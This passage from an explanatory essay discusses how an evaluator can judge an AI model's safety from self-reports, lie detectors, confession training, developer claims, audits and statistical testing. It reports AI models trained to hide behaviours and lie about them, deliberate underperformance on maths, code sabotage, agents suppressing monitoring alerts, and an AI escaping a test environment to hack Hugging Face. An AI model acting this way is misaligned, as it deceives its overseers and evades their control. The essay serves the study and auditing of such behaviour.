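Two other methods deal with behaviour that comes from training rather than the prompt. Both use an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model without changing its original ones. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a single adapter on many models with known behaviours, so that each model describes its own behaviours when the adapter is attached. An auditor can then attach the same adapter to a new model.

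*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, July 2026) tested that approach on eight versions of the open model Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. For example, one version switched to French when a prompt contained a rare marker, and another added a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes but gave safe recipes for other food. How often the shared adapter produced a correct report varied by version, from every time to never. Where it was never correct, it almost always described a behaviour that the model didn't have.

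Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new adapter for each model. They run up to 500 of the model's training examples and the same number of ordinary prompts through the model, and record its internal activity just before it answers. The average difference in activity between the two sets is a pattern associated with what the model learned. The new adapter keeps this pattern active while the model answers general questions, such as whether anything about its responses is unusual. The training also stops the model from performing the behaviour, such as answering in French, when it should be describing it.

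This method detected all seven hidden behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. It also worked on a model that had become broadly harmful in ways that its training data didn't make obvious. However, the auditor needs the model's weights and training data, so the developer has to cooperate and hand over the right data. The method also looks for what a model learned from one small dataset, while a tendency to sabotage could come from any stage of a much longer training process.

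The training prompts also push the model towards reporting something, because they start its answer with "Yes." To interpret a report about her own model, an evaluator would need to know how often the adapter reports a hidden behaviour in models that have none.

### Checking a statement with a lie detector

An evaluator who can't make a model honest might still be able to detect when it lies. In *Did you lie?* (June 2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tested four lie detectors for the UK's AI Security Institute. They reported results for 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that they had prompted to lie about trivia. They also trained 13 model organisms to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One kind deliberately did badly on maths questions asked in English, and another invented academic citations about AI safety.

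They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it clears. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Three of the detectors use the model's internal activity or the probabilities it gives to possible replies:

| What the detector examines | Score on prompted lies | Score on trained liars |
|---|---|---|
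| Internal activity while the model makes the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Internal activity while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models when the lies were prompted. But two of three detectors did little better than guessing on models trained to lie.

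The detectors seem to fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to behave like one kind of trained liar, which assumed that the user was a woman, or a man, and denied knowing the user's gender. The detectors based on the statement itself and on unrelated questions did badly again, so they did badly on this kind of lie whether it came from training or prompting. The "did you lie?" detector scored 0.85 on the prompted lies, which suggests that training had made the trained model's lies harder for it to detect.

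An evaluator can't tell from balanced accuracy alone how much evidence a clean result provides. A detector could score 0.65 by catching 65% of lies and clearing 65% of honest statements. If every unsafe model's denial were a lie, a clean result from this detector would have a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9. A detector that caught 31% of lies and cleared 99% of honest statements would have the same balanced accuracy, but its clean result would have a ratio of only 0.99 / 0.69, or about 1.4. Its alarms would be rare but very informative, since a lie would be 31 times as likely as an honest statement to set one off.

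An AI judge that read each model's chain of thought got the best result on the models trained to lie, scoring 0.82. That score is probably too high because of how Cooney and colleagues chose those models.

### Proving what a model believes

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. If a developer trains a model to claim that the sky is green, the model may still represent the sky as blue, in which case it is lying. But it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to say so as a reflex. The model gives the same answer in all three cases, but a lie detector should flag only the first.

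To test a lie detector, researchers have to know what the model believes, and finding that out is already a kind of lie detection. They have to leave out any lie they can't expose some other way, so a detector may look better in tests than it would be in practice.

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For their own, they kept only examples in which the chain of thought clearly stated the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, a model that secretly believed the user was a woman used feminine forms when translating a sentence about going to a bakery into French. The models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% or 78% of such tasks, depending on the base model, and the maths models reasoned about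 underperforming in 94% of new maths problems. This is good evidence of belief, but the selection favours a judge that reads the reasoning, because it excludes models that hide their beliefs there too.

They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, although a weak signal could still help in a wider audit. The evaluator has a further problem, because her model's beliefs may not match its behaviour. It might hide flaws without believing that it does, and even a perfect lie detector would then classify its denial as honest.

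### False confessions

Models can also confess to behaviours they don't have. Cooney and colleagues asked three ordinary models about four of the hidden behaviours, which they had not trained these models to show. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model that many audit experiments rely on, falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each behaviour, while two newer Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. When asked directly, the Llama model also said it had a hidden objective, though nobody had given it one.

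In a separate set of 11 questions about deliberate underperformance, Llama 3.3 70B gave three false confessions and a smaller Llama model gave six. Three other models from Google and OpenAI gave none. An evaluator therefore can't apply one model's false-confession rate to another. She needs to measure the rate on models as similar as possible to hers, and to do so after the confession training, because training that increases true confessions may also increase false ones.

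### What a trained model's denial is worth

Suppose that the developer has given the evaluator's model confession training. She assumes that 90% of unsafe models trained this way would admit a tendency to sabotage their work, which is somewhat below the rate Li and colleagues achieved with objectives in the prompt. She also assumes that 5% of safe models would falsely admit it. Among 1,000 models, 100 of them unsafe, the answers would be:

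| The model's answer | Safe models | Unsafe models | Chance that a model giving this answer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the tendency | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Admits the tendency | 45 | 90 | 67% |

A denial now has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5, compared with 1.04 for the untrained model. It raises the odds of safety from 9:1 to 85.5:1, just short of the 100:1 she needs for general release.

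Even if no safe model ever confessed falsely, the ratio for a denial would be only 10, and the odds that the model was safe would be 90 to 1. As with the untrained model, false confessions matter mainly for interpreting an admission. If 20% of safe models confessed falsely, as with Llama, the chance that a model admitting the tendency was unsafe would fall from 67% to 33%. If 2.5% did, the chance would be 80%.

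The 90% also assumes that the training works for sabotage. It may have worked on word counts and invented facts but not on a tendency that the model has reason to hide, much as the lie detectors worked on prompted lies and mostly failed on trained ones. If she puts the chance of this at 30%, and assumes that the model would then answer like an untrained one, the probabilities of a denial become:

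**if the model is safe: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.962**

**if the model is unsafe: 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.355**

The ratio falls to about 2.7. The odds of safety are now about 24 to 1, which leaves a 3.9% chance that the model is unsafe.

Most of the remaining danger comes from the possibility that the training failed. Of the 100 unsafe models in every 1,000, she should expect about 35.5 to deny the tendency. About 28.5 of those denials come from the case in which the training failed. Better training results on other tasks would therefore help less than evidence that the training carries over to sabotage.

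Raising the admission rate from 90% to 98% would only increase the ratio to about 3.2. Even if every unsafe model admitted being unsafe whenever the training worked, the evaluator could release the model based on its denial only if the chance that the training had failed were below about 9%.

She could reduce the 30% by having the developer apply the same confession training to model organisms that hide flaws in code and deny it, then counting how many confess. She would want organisms whose sabotage came from training rather than a prompt, and some evidence that they represent what they are doing as sabotage.

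Confession training is already useful for the small monitored trial, which she would otherwise approve without asking the model anything. If she asks, and allows for the 30% chance of failure, about 99 models in 1,000 would admit the tendency, about 34 of them safe and 65 unsafe. Refusing the safe ones would add about 170 to the total loss, at 5 each, but refusing the unsafe ones would avoid about 2,580, at 40 each. Asking therefore reduces the total loss by about 2,400, compared with 155 without the training.

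That benefit could disappear if developers use confessions to train away bad behaviour. ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may then stop working, because the training would favour dishonest models that misbehave as well as honest models that don't. OpenAI keeps the confession from affecting the reward for the answer, but a refused trial still gives a developer a reason to retrain the model until it stops admitting anything. Before relying on a denial, the evaluator needs to know whether earlier versions of the model confessed and, if so, what the developer changed afterwards.

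## Weighing what the developer says

Only the developer can tell the evaluator whether earlier versions of the model confessed and what it changed afterwards. Its staff also assure her that the model never sabotages anything, so she asks how they know. They answer that engineers read 1,000 transcripts of the model's programming work and found no hidden flaws. She can't check this statement yet because she hasn't seen the transcripts, but it describes something the engineers could observe.

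### How much the statement can add

Suppose that any developer with a safe model would say this. A developer with an unsafe model would say it too, unless its engineers noticed the sabotage and the company was then honest enough to admit it or at least to keep quiet. Let *d* be the chance that the engineers would notice, and *a* the chance that the company would then hold back from making the statement. The likelihood ratio is:

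**1 / (1 − *d* × *a*)**

If she puts both chances at 70%, the ratio is 1 / 0.51, or about 2, and her odds that the model is safe rise from 9 to 1 to about 18 to 1. If the company would never lie but its engineers would notice sabotage only 70% of the time, the ratio is 3.3, so honesty can't make up for a weak review. To release the model on this statement alone, she would need a ratio above 11.1, so *d* × *a* would have to exceed 0.91. If the two chances are equal, each has to be above 95%.

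She can't measure either chance directly, but she can ask what the developer gains if she believes it. A release brings in customers and keeps the company level with its competitors, which gives it a reason to describe the transcripts favorably. Statements that go against the developer's interests deserve more weight, because a company has little reason to invent them. For example, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general noted that OpenAI had itself reported in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

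She should also ask what the developer could have shown her. The developer may have good reasons not to send 1,000 transcripts to an outsider, but there are safer ways to give access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe some that other industries already use, such as letting auditors read sensitive files under a non-disclosure agreement, on the company's premises or on monitored devices. They recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. If the developer refuses even a supervised reading in its own office, she has more reason to count the refusal against it.

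The transcripts also have to match the claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company tested and whether that matches its claim. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about a model's reasoning. Similarly, the developer's 1,000 transcripts might come from short tasks inside the company, while customers will give the model whole projects.

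### What happens if the statement is false

A developer that expects a penalty for making a false statement is more likely to admit what it knows. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The law also bars the largest developers from misstating how well they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

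The law defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A false promise about hidden flaws in ordinary customers' programs would probably fall outside it. The law also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that looked for sabotage with ordinary care and missed it faces little risk of penalty. The ban may therefore raise *a*, but it gives a developer no reason to raise *d* by looking harder.

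### Whether companies' reports support their conclusions

Developers usually present their safety claims in a published report with test results, which looks more solid than an assurance. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined the reports of 2025 and found that the results often didn't support the conclusions. In one of his examples, OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI observed that the fourth was close to saturation, meaning that it had become too easy to distinguish strong models. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices create biological threats, without explaining how it reached that conclusion or which scores would have changed it.

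The other companies left similar gaps. Google DeepMind shared six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. OpenAI reasoned that its models' hacking abilities weren't dangerous because the models didn't do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. Stein-Perlman accepts that DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, but DeepMind hadn't stated its thresholds either.

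When a company calls its model safe without saying what score would have changed its conclusion, an evaluator can't estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the company would be to call a safe model safe than an unsafe one. If no score would have led the company to call the model dangerous, it would have called an unsafe model safe too, so the ratio is 1 and the conclusion is not evidence of safety. If the company had published a threshold before testing, the evaluator would at least know that the tests could have led to a different conclusion.

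Stein-Perlman also argues that the companies didn't try hard enough to draw out what their models could do. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic ran part of a test of AI research skills, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already gotten 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own AI research test, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A jump that large is unsurprising, because a model that succeeds in 15% of single attempts will succeed at least once in eight independent attempts about 73% of the time.

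In Meta's case, other researchers repeated some hacking tests with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that the model wasn't dangerous, so Meta had reached a true conclusion by bad reasoning. His criticism is therefore a reason to give the companies' reports less weight, but it doesn't show that their models were unsafe.

Commenters on the post partly defended the companies. One argued that very high thresholds are reasonable because tests leave out the long memory and continuous learning that real work demands, so a model can do well on them and still be little practical help. That is plausible for some tests, but the companies should have made and supported the argument themselves. The same commenter couldn't see why, given this argument, Anthropic had judged one of its two new models potentially dangerous and cleared the other.

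The evaluator's claim about sabotage had even less support in these reports. When a reader brought up Anthropic's alignment tests, Stein-Perlman replied that he had written only about capabilities because the companies said their safety conclusions depended on those. A report from that period could describe a model's bad behaviour at length without the release decision depending on any of it.

Reporting practices were still shifting in 2026. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic averaged 5 trials on GPQA for some models and 10 for others. OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 attempts on a mathematics test, then over 8, and later seems to have dropped the vote and given the model tools. Each choice may have been sensible, but readers couldn't tell how much of a change in the score came from the model.

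### Earlier claims and later incidents

The developer's record helps the evaluator estimate both chances. She should lower *d* if past claims turned out false because staff had missed something, and *a* if staff knew and the company kept quiet. But an incident refutes an earlier claim only if it involves the behaviour, system and period the claim covered, so trouble with one model doesn't make a "low risk" rating given to a different model a few months earlier false.

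OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows why the wording and dates of a developer's statements matter. On 21 July 2026, the company announced that its AI had escaped an isolated test environment, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and hacked into Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape "despite assuring the public" that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight.

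If OpenAI gave that assurance about these tests, the incident is strong evidence against it. The complaint alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, which is hard to reconcile with constant oversight. If OpenAI was describing other tests, or controls that it added later, the incident is much weaker evidence against the assurance. The incident doesn't refute any claim about hidden flaws in customers' code, but it is a reason to doubt that OpenAI would notice them.

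OpenAI replies that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that no court has ruled on the allegations. California is suing under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which covers fraudulent business practices. It is asking for $2,500 per violation and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. Losing those profits could be a much stronger deterrent than the fines.

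The state also relies on OpenAI's own count of more than 80 occasions in its tests when agents escaped the company's control. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, since 80 failures in 1,000 runs would be far worse than 80 in ten million. A company that monitors its agents closely will also find more failures than one that hardly looks, so the count might be a reason to raise *d*, even though it is bad news about the agents. It is weaker evidence for *a*, because the attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in October and the company may have had little choice about supplying the figure.

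An evaluator can tally how many of a developer's past claims turned out to be false, counting only those that someone checked. Suppose the developer made 20 claims specific enough to fail, outsiders checked 8 of them, and 2 of those were false. The error rate is 25% (2 of 8), not 10% (2 of 20). Even 25% might be too high, because people tend to check the claims they already suspect.

### What an auditor still takes on the company's word

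An outside auditor can replace some of these guesses with observation. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an auditor must take on trust. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, heads AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 to promote such audits.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Tests one system for a few weeks and reads some internal documents | The company's statements are largely true |
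| 2: moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading samples of its logs and interviewing staff | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
| 3: high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4: very high | Continuously checks hardware and tamper-evident records, expecting that the company may try to cheat | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks |

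At Level 1, an auditor could read the engineers' summary of the 1,000 transcripts and question the person in charge. The auditor would catch a summary that contradicted the company's own documents, but not one that left things out on purpose.

At Level 2, the auditor could read a sample of the transcripts. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 contain a hidden flaw. A random sample of 100 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them, so an auditor who can recognise such flaws would probably discover that the engineers had been careless. But if someone at the company removed those 20 transcripts first, the auditor could read every remaining one and find no flaws. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect the two lower levels to catch mistakes much more reliably than fraud. At Level 3, the auditor could take the transcripts straight from the company's systems, which makes it much harder for anyone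 there to remove some unnoticed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate very roughly that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered Level 3 very difficult at best and Level 4 infeasible.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks much like Level 1. METR (2026) had access to the finished model and its raw chain of thought, and used OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. Readers can't tell whether those teams asked for changes. METR disclosed the arrangement at the top of the post, though, so readers can allow for it.

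Questionnaires are likely to remain part of this work. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess whole companies for the risk of losing control of AI, partly using information it requested from them. An auditor who asks for 30 documents and checks five still relies on the company for the other 25, and a good audit report would list which documents the auditor checked.

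MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and to publish summaries. AVERI notes that the European code already commits its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. A compliance audit checks whether a company meets its obligations, so a developer with no obligation to test for sabotage could pass one without having done so.

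### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 several AI companies promised outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. At the end of the month both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

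The main argument for embedding evaluators is that outsiders usually arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some serious risks appear while a company is still using a model internally, and others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports its point about timing.

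More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, signing in a personal capacity, set out what they would need in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September:

1. Evaluators are independent. They keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
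3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence. The company can ask only for time-limited redactions that protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding doesn't depend on staying in favour.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

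Even all of this would only let evaluators find something out. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. A developer could truthfully announce that a respected organisation has full access to its logs whether or not the logs contained sabotage. The announcement's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 until someone reads the logs and reports what they found.

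### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed its first agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. Each assessor has its own task and its own limits:

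| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests missed | One training run; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, isn't settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
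| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

METR can choose what to investigate and how within its one training run. Transluce also plans a further study, in 2027, of how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire's work is closer to a technical service than to an audit, so it is useful for improving the models but less useful to an outsider deciding whether to believe OpenAI.

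Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold data simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published with them.

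Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that an agent once tried to switch off its monitor. If Apollo finds the attempt in the logs, it can cite them as direct evidence. If OpenAI confirms the attempt, Apollo can report the company's formal statement, which is credible because the admission is unwelcome. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't find the attempt in the logs, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the engineer said.

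Readers can still learn something from a refusal. If OpenAI would decline such a request 20% of the time when a safety claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, a refusal cuts the odds that the claim is true to a third of what they were, for example from 9:1 to 3:1. Readers learn less if OpenAI refuses because the engineer was only passing on a rumour. Apollo could help by stating which of its conclusions each refusal affects.

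The critics mostly object that the terms fall short of the pledge. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so someone with bad news about a model might well say nothing.

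Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also quotes Nathan Calvin, who calls METR's task "extremely narrow" but considers the collaborations reasonable if they are a first step. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed go further, saying the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over access that Altman had already publicly promised.

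OpenAI answers that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Both arrangements reduce the problem but leave the decision with OpenAI.

Several of these restrictions matter less when the question is narrow. METR can look for misbehaviour in a training run without reading Slack if it has the run's records. But an assessor who wants to know whether OpenAI has concealed an incident needs to talk to people OpenAI didn't choose. The agreements could produce good evidence about particular models but little about how candid the company is. Altman's pledge is an earlier claim that anyone can check, and judging by the published terms, OpenAI has so far kept only part of it.

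Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly questions whether Anthropic's programme will create meaningful oversight. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This could happen if customers treated an assessor's presence as a certificate of safety and never read how little the assessor had examined.

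### Claims carried over from an earlier model

Sometimes a developer does have direct evidence, but about a different model. Suppose evaluators had tested version 2.0 of the programming model so thoroughly that they were 99.5% confident it was safe. The developer now offers version 2.1, the same model with some extra training, and argues that the old results still apply. If the extra training had a 3% chance of introducing a tendency to sabotage, the probability that version 2.1 is safe is 0.995 × 0.97, or about 96.5%. The odds that the model is safe fall from 199 to 1 to about 28 to 1. Version 2.1 would meet the 100 to 1 odds needed for release only if the chance that the training introduced this tendency were below about 0.5%.

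Extra training can change a model's behavior far outside the subject it covers. The researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 made it broadly harmful with only 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. They chose that data to cause harm, and most developers train on better material, so 3% may be too high a figure for an ordinary update. But a developer that hasn't tested the new version can't show that the figure is below 0.5%.

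Changes around the model can also matter. UK AISI calls for new tests after release when there are changes such as new tools, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can work with at once) or fine-tuning for a specific field. Brundage and colleagues also list relaxed filters and different rules for routing some users' requests. For example, version 2.0 might never have hidden a flaw in its code while a person reviewed all of it, but version 2.1 might be able to publish code by itself.

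Evaluators sometimes want to apply results from one model to another for practical reasons. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* considers doing most of the testing on a "proxy" model that is available earlier than the release model and sufficiently similar to it. It leaves open the scientific question of how to define similarity precisely.

For capabilities, the inference also depends on the reference model's test results. Google could reason from Gemini 3 Pro to the weaker Flash because Pro had reached none of Google's critical levels. Anthropic's 2025 comparison was less helpful. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it had concluded that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities. As Stein-Perlman points out, a model can be weaker than a possibly dangerous one and still be dangerous.

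Under the European code's exemption for a "similarly safe or safer" model, the conditions on reference models prevent a developer from using an exempted update as the reference for the next one. This is a useful safeguard against gradual change. Suppose a developer released five updates in a row, each with a 1% chance of introducing the tendency, and justified each by its similarity to the last. Confidence that the model lacks the tendency would fall from 99.5% to about 94.6%, though no single update would look alarming. The code instead requires the fifth update to be similar to the original reference model.

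The code doesn't require scores for propensities, so an evaluator can ask the developer to list every difference between versions 2.0 and 2.1 and to repeat the old sabotage tests on the new version. Repeating a test usually takes much less work than designing it did, so a developer that prefers to argue that the versions are similar should be able to explain that choice.

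## Working out what direct tests can establish

Suppose the developer agrees to test version 2.1 directly. The model completes 500 programming tasks in which it could have hidden a flaw, and independent reviewers find none. This is the kind of evidence the evidence-only rule requires, but a model that hides a flaw in 1 task in 1,000 would hide none in 500 tasks about 61% of the time. The evaluator must work out what a clean result rules out before she can say whether it is enough.

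### The rule of three

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, statisticians can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

To see why, let *p* be the share of trials in which the model misbehaves. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluator wants the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

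**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

***p* ≈ 3/*n***

Her 500 clean tasks therefore give an upper bound of 0.6%, six times the limit in her claim. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 clean tasks. If the reviewers find one hidden flaw, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and she needs about 4,700 tasks in total with no second flaw.

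The 95% means that any model with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in at least 95% of such runs. The probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the bound also depends on her prior.

The bound covers only the flaws reviewers notice. If they find 3 of every 10 flaws she plants, a model that hides flaws in 1 task in 1,000 gets caught in only 3 tasks in 10,000. She then needs 10,000 clean tasks instead of 3,000.

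### How many clean trials the evaluator needs

To decide about release, she needs a likelihood ratio as well as an upper bound. She starts with a simple assumption, that a safe model never hides a flaw and an unsafe one does so in 1% of trials. A safe model is then certain to pass, and the ratio for *n* clean trials is:

**1 / 0.99ⁿ**

She needs a ratio above 11.1 to raise her odds from 9:1 to more than 100:1. The ratio is 11.05 after 239 clean trials and 11.16 after 240, so she needs 240. Of every 1,000 models, the 900 safe ones would pass, along with about 9 of the 100 unsafe ones.

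The number of trials grows quickly if unsafe models misbehave less often:

| How often an unsafe model hides a flaw | Clean trials needed for release |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 240 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 24,100 |

A model that hides a flaw in 1 task in 10,000 would meet her claim, which allows up to 1 in 1,000. But she might want a stricter limit for worse kinds of sabotage, such as building a secret way into a bank's payment system. If customers give the model a million tasks, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 100 acts of sabotage that serious.

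Running 24,100 programming tasks isn't especially hard, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. Checking the results is harder. If a careful review takes an hour, one person can check 240 tasks in six weeks, but 24,100 would take about twelve years.

### Why testing alone can't show extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested AI models for sabotage. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show that a piece of software meets such a requirement.

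Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing, in conditions like those of real use, and that its failure rate is constant but unknown. An observer who had no view about the rate beforehand should then calculate the chance of *s* more hours without a failure as:

**t / (t + s)**

When *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half, so a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Somebody would have to watch a program run perfectly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

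The formula gives almost the same answer for tasks. After 3,000 clean tasks, the chance that the model completes the next million without hiding a flaw is about 0.3%. This is compatible with the rule of three, because a model that hides flaws in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks can still hide hundreds in a million.

An observer who already had good reason to trust the program could be more confident, but Littlewood and Strigini show that much of that confidence would come from the prior. If engineers can test the program for only 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, they essentially have to believe that before they start testing.

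They doubt that a good record can justify such a belief. If a method of building software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no view about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight good models in a row would give 9/10, the same as the evaluator's prior. To reach odds of 100 to 1 from the record alone, the developer would need 99 good models in a row, made in much the same way.

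Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either. Engineers testing a command and control system fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The most common faults tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so if the evaluator finds sabotage and the developer retrains the model, the evaluator should restart her count of clean trials from zero.

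Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, came to the same conclusion about statistical testing.

### What a benchmark can certify

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out similar limits for AI safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Kaur allows for the fact that acceptable models sometimes fail too, and compares a harm rate that is too high with an acceptable rate half as large. The likelihood ratio for *n* clean prompts is then:

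**((1 − acceptable rate) / (1 − unacceptable rate))ⁿ**

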